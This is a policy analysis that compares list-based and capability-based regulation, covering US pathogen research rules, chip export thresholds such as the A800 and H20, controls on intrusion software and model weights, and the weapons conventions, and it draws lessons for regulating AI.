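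The broadest figure on under-inclusion comes from another 2009 survey, which covered life scientists in general. More than two-thirds of those who said their work had dual-use potential would have fallen outside the later federal policy on dual-use research, which applied only to certain experiments with certain pathogens. This is the closest available figure to a miss rate, but it probably overstates the problem, because the scientists judged their own work and some of what they reported may have posed little danger. For example, someone who studies how a crop fungus spreads could reasonably say their work has dual-use potential.

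List entries can also be too broad. The Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinate their export controls, lists "SARS-related coronaviruses", which read literally includes the virus that causes COVID-19. Millett and colleagues warn that this wording, which also appears in national export rules outside the United States, may have restricted researchers' access to the virus when it was already spreading widely and vaccines and treatments were urgently needed. The US Commerce Department clarified the point in its own rules, but the Australia Group had not done so by 2023. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite 13 documented cases by 2016 in which doubts about where one species ends and another begins led to the destruction of microbe collections.

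Millett and colleagues would still use lists to control access to whole organisms, especially where possession is a crime. They object mainly to governments using the same lists for other purposes, such as deciding which research needs oversight or which synthetic DNA orders need checking. For those purposes, they would define the dangerous function directly. For example, since 2019 the organisers of iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, have required teams to get approval before certain activities, whatever organism they use. One such activity is creating a gene drive, which makes offspring more likely to inherit a chosen trait.

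However, a function criterion can also cover too much. Virulence factors are features that help bacteria cause disease, but nearly 70% of those found in disease-causing bacteria also occur in bacteria that cause no disease. A rule covering every gene associated with virulence would therefore apply to a lot of ordinary microbiology.

### How federal research policy changed

The United States also sets conditions on the life sciences research it funds, and those conditions have changed much more than the Select Agent Program has. A 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" required review only if a project involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was also one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible. A 2014 policy also required universities and other institutions to identify and review such projects.

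Guidance issued in 2017 defined the most dangerous research by function. It covered work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen of any species that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. Millett and colleagues point out that "reasonably anticipated" could mean that a researcher *wouldn't be surprised if* this happened, or *would be surprised if it didn't*. An experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing a more contagious virus would need review on the looser reading but not on the stricter one.

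In 2024 the government combined these approaches in one policy, with a longer list of agents for dual-use research and a separate category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and halted "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, defined the dangerous kind as research that enhances the pathogenicity or transmissibility of an agent or toxin. NIH would end funding for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else until a new policy was in place.

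The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026. The government describes it as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Federal agencies may not fund research with any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

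1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of natural life;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
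6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

This is also a closed list, and it closely follows the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The government has removed the list of organisms and kept the list of outcomes. The test of societal consequences now separates the few dangerous experiments from the many that change a microbe in some way, as the list of 15 agents used to do.

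The definition of those consequences is very broad, covering "substantially negative" effects on critical areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors, even tourism and fishing, can together meet the definition. Any contribution the research makes to medical countermeasures should count in its favour. The table compares the 2012 and 2026 policies on four federally funded experiments.

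| Experiment | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Making plague bacteria resistant to an antibiotic | Needs review, because plague is a listed agent | Almost certainly prohibited |
| Making H2N2 influenza more transmissible | Not covered, because H2N2 is unlisted | Almost certainly prohibited |
| Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a new drug | Not covered, because tuberculosis is unlisted | Depends on the likely consequences for society |
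| Creating a mirror bacterium | Not covered | Prohibited if serious consequences are possible |

The 2026 policy clearly covers H2N2 and mirror organisms better. The tuberculosis experiment is harder to judge because it has one of the seven outcomes, but the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. A researcher might conclude that the experiment poses no serious threat to society, while an official might worry that a resistant strain would overwhelm a large city's clinics.

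The wording also leaves the line between a ban and a review unclear. The policy prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but work that "could potentially" have one may go ahead if a new federal review board finds that it is not in the banned category. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely, but the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". A scientist who puts the chance at 5% can be fairly sure of needing a review, but can't tell from the text whether the project is already banned.

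The policy mostly exempts research done on a computer. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a virus, as long as no foreign entity of concern takes part. The ban applies when a federally funded laboratory proposes to make the virus. The policy would therefore not cover an AI model merely because it could design dangerous viruses, although the White House must convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

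The 2026 policy leaves the select agent rules in force, so the United States still uses a list of organisms to decide who must register, and applies the broader test as a condition of public funding. Fair-notice arguments support a similar arrangement, with precise lists for crimes and general criteria for other duties. But an institution that breaks the broader rules can still lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that their compliance is "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue over false statements made to obtain its money.

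### The cost of a vaguer test

The suspensions under the 2025 order are the clearest evidence of how easily each kind of rule can be administered. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Some others studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Tuberculosis was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, so an official applying that list could have cleared the tuberculosis projects in minutes. Some of them may have been dangerous, but a pause like this delays safe projects for as long as risky ones.

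Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told reporters that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict because it is so unclear how it will be applied. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, described it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Huxiu adds that researchers struggle to tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer called instead for investment in safer facilities and training.

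The government justifies the policy by the size of the possible harm. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, set out three principles, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026): some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and those who fail to assess or report them will be held accountable. The second principle is a reasonable response to the gaps in the old lists. No official can list an organism that nobody has made yet, and the scientist planning to make it will probably know about the danger first. The principle also gives the scientist considerable discretion, because a project normally reaches the review board only after its leader, the university or the funding agency has flagged it. The board may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders report no such risk.

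The 2026 policy also spreads the work over many more people. Under the select agent rules, about 300 institutions need to know the requirements in detail. Under the 2026 policy, every institution with federal life sciences funding must assess all its life sciences research, including work that other sponsors pay for. If 40,000 projects a year each took two hours to check, the total would be 80,000 hours, most of them spent on experiments that raise no concern. A short list of organisms could reduce this time if it were used only to flag projects for immediate full review, but researchers would still have to consider all other projects.

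Official guidance could settle many of these questions. One passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-November 2026 (120 days) to publish it, while another gives them 180 days. The review board was due within 90 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, said that flagged projects would stay on hold until both the guidance and the board were in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused, and some researchers had by then been waiting about a year. A function criterion that takes effect before anyone has explained how to apply it can in effect ban much more research than intended.

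### Canada's combination of lists and risk assessment

Canada avoids some of these problems by using lists for a different purpose. As Anderson-Samways and Acharya described the system in 2023, any laboratory doing controlled activities with human pathogens or toxins needs a government licence, whoever funds the work. A laboratory seeking a licence for scientific research must submit a plan for managing its risks, including the risk of misuse. Staff must also report any activity that could make a human pathogen more virulent, more able to cause disease or easier to pass on.

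Canada has lists of dangerous pathogens. It prohibits work with smallpox and applies especially strict rules to a group of "security sensitive" agents, which account for only 0.2% of all regulated laboratory work. The other 99.8% is still regulated, but under lighter rules. A laboratory that engineered an unlisted virus to spread more easily would still have to assess and report the risk. Leaving a pathogen off the list therefore does less damage than it would if the list alone determined who is covered.

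This is a sensible design, but the evidence for it is mostly expert opinion. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite biosecurity researchers who say it addresses "key elements" of the problem, and they doubt it covers everything. No one has compared accident rates under the Canadian and American systems, or counted the dangerous experiments that Canada stopped and the United States would have allowed.

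Britain also requires risk assessments, but its main rules apply to genetic modification, so they depend on the technique used, as the European law on modified crops does. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that these rules miss experiments in which a scientist makes a virus more dangerous by passing it repeatedly from one animal to another, without editing its genes. NIH's biosafety guidelines are similarly restricted to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In a draft policy released in August 2026 and summarised by NIH (2026), the agency proposed to cover biological hazards more generally, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the change would also remove red tape for low-risk research.

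### What biology can tell AI regulators

For AI, Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend combining fixed checklists for well-understood dangers with case-by-case risk assessment for uncertain ones. They also see the Select Agent Program as a precedent for licensing AI development before release, because it covers research as well as finished products. The case for covering research is particularly strong in biology, where a worker can catch a disease merely by handling a sample. An unreleased AI model can also be dangerous, for instance if someone steals it. But while regulators already know that Ebola is harmful, they would have to establish what an AI model can do before deciding whether it is dangerous enough to justify a licence.

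The biological record shows that a government can use a list to license and inspect hundreds of research institutions for years, and that it can take six years to add an obvious item to that list. Both findings are more about how government works than about biology, so they probably apply to AI too. The programme's scale is more relevant to supervising developers than users. A regulator that can inspect 300 laboratories could plausibly inspect a dozen AI companies, but the programme offers no precedent for supervising millions of people.

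We can't conclude from this record that function criteria prevent more harm than lists do. Millett and colleagues document many gaps but don't trace an attack or outbreak to any of them. The government's change of approach isn't good evidence that the new approach works either. A government under pressure to act may choose a broad rule because the old one looks inadequate, before anyone has tested the new one. American biosecurity rules have often followed alarming events. Congress extended the Select Agent Program from transfers to possession after the attacks of 2001, and concern about laboratory accidents grew after COVID-19.

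The history also helps explain why lists survive long after experts identify their faults. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council considered whether regulators could replace the select agent list by predicting how dangerous an organism would be from its genetic sequence. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades, and perhaps for more than a century. It instead suggested a database of sequences that deserved a "yellow flag". By 2023, Millett and colleagues thought better software had made some prediction of function practical. A federal committee proposed in 2015 that the CDC explore a risk-based approach to select agents, but the proposal had little effect. One former official said CDC staff feared that they lacked the expertise and might be liable for a bad assessment, whereas with a checklist they could say the laboratory should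 have followed it.

AI regulators are likely to face the same pressures, and may find it even harder to hire experts because the companies they supervise want the same people. They will also have to decide how much to reveal about their tests. The 2010 committee warned that "prediction and design go hand in hand", because a tool that can recognise a dangerous sequence could help someone create one. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see a similar risk in AI, where a developer or criminal could train a model to do well on a public test of harmful behaviour. They suggest keeping such tests private or changing them often, which would make them harder to game. But a developer can't easily comply with a capability limit if the regulator won't say how it measures the capability.

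## Technical thresholds in export controls on computers, chips and software

Export controls on computers rely on published numerical limits, so a seller can usually tell from a data sheet whether it needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the main American list of controlled goods with both civilian and military uses. Its limits on AI chips are proxy thresholds, because they use a chip's speed as a stand-in for what a foreign military might eventually do with it.

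### How a control list entry works

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced entry 3A090, which covers integrated circuits, or chips, that reach two thresholds. The chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on must be at least 4,800. Exporting these chips to China requires a licence, and BIS said it would presume that most applications should be denied.

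The score multiplies speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, but ignored the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Companies still calculated the score in several different ways, and BIS had to rewrite the instructions a year later.

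The entry applies whatever the buyer intends. Many older controls covered Americans only if they knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made this very hard to know. This is a fairly good argument for a capability criterion when the buyer is a large state that can hide how it uses a chip.

BIS originally extended the controls to anything "identified elsewhere" on its list that matched the chip entry's performance. Exporters objected that this could be impossible to apply, and one commenter estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the phrase with nine named entries, each with its own paragraph for items that reach the performance figures. Companies still have to apply a capability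 test, but the rule now lists the entries to which it applies.

### Computer limits in the 1990s and 2000s

Long before AI chips, American officials rated computers by a similar number, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, this figure indicated a computer's raw speed but not how well it would perform a given task. The most contested limits applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

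| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. According to GAO, the Commerce Department believed that a control works only if its limit is above the level buyers can easily get elsewhere, so officials raised the limit to keep up with the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the President set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001.

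This spared sellers of ordinary business machines from applying for licences, but the limit no longer tracked the potential for harm. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. Raising the limit between July and September 2000 did not make those machines any less useful to a weapons designer.

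The other problem was that the limit applied to one machine at a time, so a buyer could import eight computers of 10,000 MTOPS each without a licence and link them together. By May 1999 engineers had used ordinary parts to build such clusters with a performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. One Indian facility that the Commerce Department had publicly named as a weapons risk was advertising its own cluster design.

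GAO called the system "ineffective", which is perhaps a little too strong. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told its auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The limit couldn't keep the computing power from buyers, but it still took up their time and skilled labour.

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single machine's performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2006, officials had switched to a new unit, Weighted TeraFLOPS, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*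 (2006). A better unit can compare machines more fairly, but it doesn't slow the market for faster computers or stop people from linking machines together.

### The A100, A800 and H20

The 2022 chip entry partly accounted for clustering by covering only chips with fast connections to other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the underlying assumption that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to network large numbers of chips.

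Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the limit, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia needed to reduce only one of these figures to sell a version in China. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, it left the processor unchanged, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and called the result the A800. A spokesperson told Reuters that the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". The A800 had gone into production before BIS published the rule, because officials had already restricted the A100 by letter.

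For work that fits on one chip, an A800 is as good as an A100. The A800's slower connections matter when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. Nvidia then made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, the H100. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. Those models surprised many American officials.

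In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed to identify restricted chips, as National Law Review noted. It renamed the old score *total processing performance* (TPP) and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest controls now apply to data-centre chips with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

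A second group, which exporters could ship to China after notifying BIS if it raised no objection, covers less powerful data-centre chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS added density to stop buyers replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had divided an A100 into three, each part would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density as the original, about 6.0. The rule would have covered all three. If Nvidia had divided the chip into four, each part would have had a TPP of 1,248, and the rule would have covered none of them.

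The table shows how both rules apply to three chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. Its specifications come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| TPP (the line above × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
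| Chip area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| October 2022 rule | Covered | Not covered: connections below 600 | Not covered: score below 4,800 |
| October 2023 rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered: TPP below 2,400, density below 3.2 |

The H20's TPP is only 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is low because Nvidia used a full-sized chip with only 78 of its 144 processing blocks active. The rule would have covered a chip with the same speed and half the size, because its density would have been about 5.8.

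Neither rule covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth strongly affects how fast a language model can answer questions, because the chip normally has to read the whole model from memory for each new piece of text. For a 70-gigabyte model serving one user, an H20, the chip designed for the restricted market, could produce at most 57 pieces of text a second because it reads 4.0 terabytes a second. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and could produce at most 48, so the H20 would be about 19% faster.

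Published comparisons of the two chips seem to conflict because they measured different things. Tom's Hardware put the H20 at up to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, which is almost exactly the ratio of their theoretical processing speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* found that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Buyers had good reason to prefer the H100 for training a large model, but not for serving a finished model to customers.

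Because the thresholds were fixed numbers, Nvidia could spend money on a new design knowing that the product would be legal on the day it was finished, and officials could check the result without investigating any customer. Nvidia's engineers also knew which properties to reduce and which they could safely improve. BIS included an exemption based on intended purpose in the 2023 entry, for chips below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. This protects makers of gaming cards, but it also gives companies a reason to word their marketing carefully.

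Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) thought the government was using the new rule to tell chipmakers "don't even bother" designing chips for China, because later rules would cover those chips too. Nvidia still designed the H20 for China, within the rule's numerical threshold. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, about 18 months after the rule, then promised licences for it three months later. Knowing the threshold was therefore less useful to chipmakers than it had seemed, since the government could change its mind about a chip that complied with it.

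BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed the controls and included memory bandwidth in the criteria. BIS now considers applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the figure that had kept the A100 out of China. The thresholds measure chips more completely than before, but officials could not have determined from any measurement how powerful a chip China should have.

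The January rule also reduces BIS's reliance on brochures. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and an exporter can send China at most half as many chips as it has sold for use in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the standard form takes 30 minutes. Collecting the sales figures and test results must take far longer, but the burden is still manageable for a handful of chipmakers.

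### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. In October 2023, BIS described Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. It also extended licence requirements to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. After the government abandoned a broader rule in 2025, the technical thresholds remained clear, but exporters were unsure whether the requirements still applied to those subsidiaries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

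A rule specifically on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said it would bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also restores licence requirements for many countries and adds them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

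This threshold corrects the main mistake of the 1990s by adding up many chips instead of judging each alone. It also combines "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers might stay below the limit at every one. It would struggle to train a single large model that way, but it could run a finished model for many users. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Such separation could be careful compliance or the start of a new way to stay under the threshold.

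Unlike designing chips around the rules, smuggling breaks them. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, by ordering them through shell companies. The manufacturer, TSMC, faced a possible fine of $1 billion. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor source of China's supply or one of its main ones.

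It is very hard to tell what the thresholds achieved. Chinese developers have used chips bought before the controls, chips designed to comply with them, and rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. They have also found ways to train models with less computing power. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 thresholds did not keep capable training hardware out of China, but we don't know how much better its models would have been with unlimited H100s. The US government also changed the rules so often that no version operated alone for long enough to judge.

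### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 governments that coordinate their export lists, agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". Members were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined the tools by function, with no performance threshold, because a list of named spyware products would have gone out of date with the next release.

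To meet the definition of intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside. Governments controlled the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

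Security researchers objected that the controls could also cover defensive work. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a phone and writes a program that uses it to get past the phone's protections. She sends the program to the manufacturer in California, with an explanation of how it works, so that engineers can fix the flaw. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Her program may do the same thing as a spy's, and the important difference is whether the device's owner has agreed to its use.

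BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 without a general exemption for such work. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan, and the organiser blamed the difficulty of complying with the controls. In response to hundreds of critical comments, the US government dropped the proposal and reopened negotiations on the international text.

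Members narrowed the control in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and they narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also excluded tools that only provide ordinary software updates. BIS's version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for most legitimate trade. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

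The function criterion had covered too much, and governments fixed it largely by listing acceptable uses and considering what the exporter knew. AI rules on cyber capability run a serious risk of the same problem, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. The original control still had some use. In 2016, Italy revoked the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. But there is no reliable count of the harmful sales that the control prevented, or of the vulnerability reports that researchers decided not to send.

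### Model weights

In January 2025 BIS tried to control AI models themselves. Its new entry, 4E091, covered *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. The entry applied only to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers had not published the weights, and only if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). It was part of a wider rule on chips and models that lawyers called the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

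BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best one with published weights. This resembled the old policy of keeping computer limits above what foreign buyers could already get, but the exemption would have expanded automatically whenever someone published a stronger model, whereas in the 1990s the President had to announce each increase. But comparing two models' power takes more judgment than reading a computer's rated speed, especially if one model is better at biology and the other at programming.

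A control on weights would also have been harder to enforce than one on chips. An employee can copy weights onto a few portable drives or send them over a network, and nothing appears to be missing because the company still has the original. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how developers would have applied the threshold or tried to avoid it. BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened its control over rented chips.

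## Catch-all clauses in weapons treaties and export law

Nvidia could design the A800 around the 2022 chip rule because the rule did not cover chips below its limits. Weapons treaties avoid this weakness by covering materials according to why someone holds them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lists no organisms. Under Article I, governments may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. It covers undiscovered organisms and those designed to escape the treaty.

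The treaty restricts substances by type and quantity because many dangerous ones have legitimate uses. Botulinum toxin is one of the deadliest poisons known, but clinics inject it to smooth wrinkles. A clinic could justify having 50 vials but not a gram of pure toxin, which is enough for more than a hundred million vials. American law applies much the same test to individuals, making it an offence to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification.

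The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons by their effects and intended use. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

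Governments can disagree about what a permitted purpose includes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement but doesn't define the term, so it was unclear whether this was law enforcement or a chemical attack. The treaty's members didn't decide until December 2021 that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

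### What chemical inspectors check

Toxic chemicals are kept in too many places, including swimming pools, for inspectors to visit them all. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore uses three lists, called schedules, to determine what companies must declare and where inspectors routinely go. The drafters wrote in the annex that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

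| Chemical | Peaceful uses | Schedule | What a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Almost none | 1 | Nearly all production |
| Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 2 | More than 1 tonne a year |
| Phosgene | Plastics | 3 | More than 30 tonnes a year |
| A-234, a Novichok nerve agent, before June 2020 | None known | None | More than 30 tonnes a year, as an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus or fluorine |
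| Chlorine | Water treatment, plastics | None | Nothing |

The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules. Syria violated it by using chlorine, which no factory has to declare. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, roughly 70% of them at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. These inspections of unlisted production covered only large plants. A laboratory that made a few grams of an unlisted nerve agent would not have appeared in any declaration unless its government voluntarily disclosed it. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site in another country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

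The Biological Weapons Convention has a broad criterion but no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme that the treaty plainly prohibited. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the programme in 1992, said one aim was to use ingredients that would pass for ordinary industrial chemicals. None of the agents was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules when the treaty took effect. Some governments avoided discussing them for years, partly because publishing their structures could help others make them.

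In March 2018, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a woman named Dawn Sturgess died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, without any amendment, already prohibited making, storing or using the nerve agent for this attack, because murder is not a purpose for which the treaty permits toxic chemicals.

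The treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, their first change to the schedules. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. From then on, governments had to declare production for permitted purposes, in small quantities and at approved sites. A government with a secret programme would presumably not have declared anything. But an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical is strong evidence of a violation, whereas the owner of an unlisted chemical can more easily claim an innocent purpose.

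Two of the new entries covered whole families of chemicals but still left a gap. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules. Its absence from the schedules again made no difference to whether using it was lawful. The general purpose criterion covered the poison in both cases, but it did not help anyone find it beforehand.

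### What an exporter is supposed to know

Export officials use catch-all clauses for a similar reason. Iraq built its weapons programmes in the 1980s partly with ordinary industrial goods from Western companies, and the United States adopted broad controls on end uses in 1991. An American company now needs a licence to export even an unlisted item if it *knows* that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. This rule and others that cover military users in particular countries are called *end-use* and *end-user* controls.

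Under the American regulations, "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. Officials can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. Suppose a dairy orders corrosion-resistant pumps from a factory in Ohio, asks for seals that no dairy needs, pays in cash and refuses free installation. The pump maker should ask more questions before shipping, even if the pumps are not on any control list.

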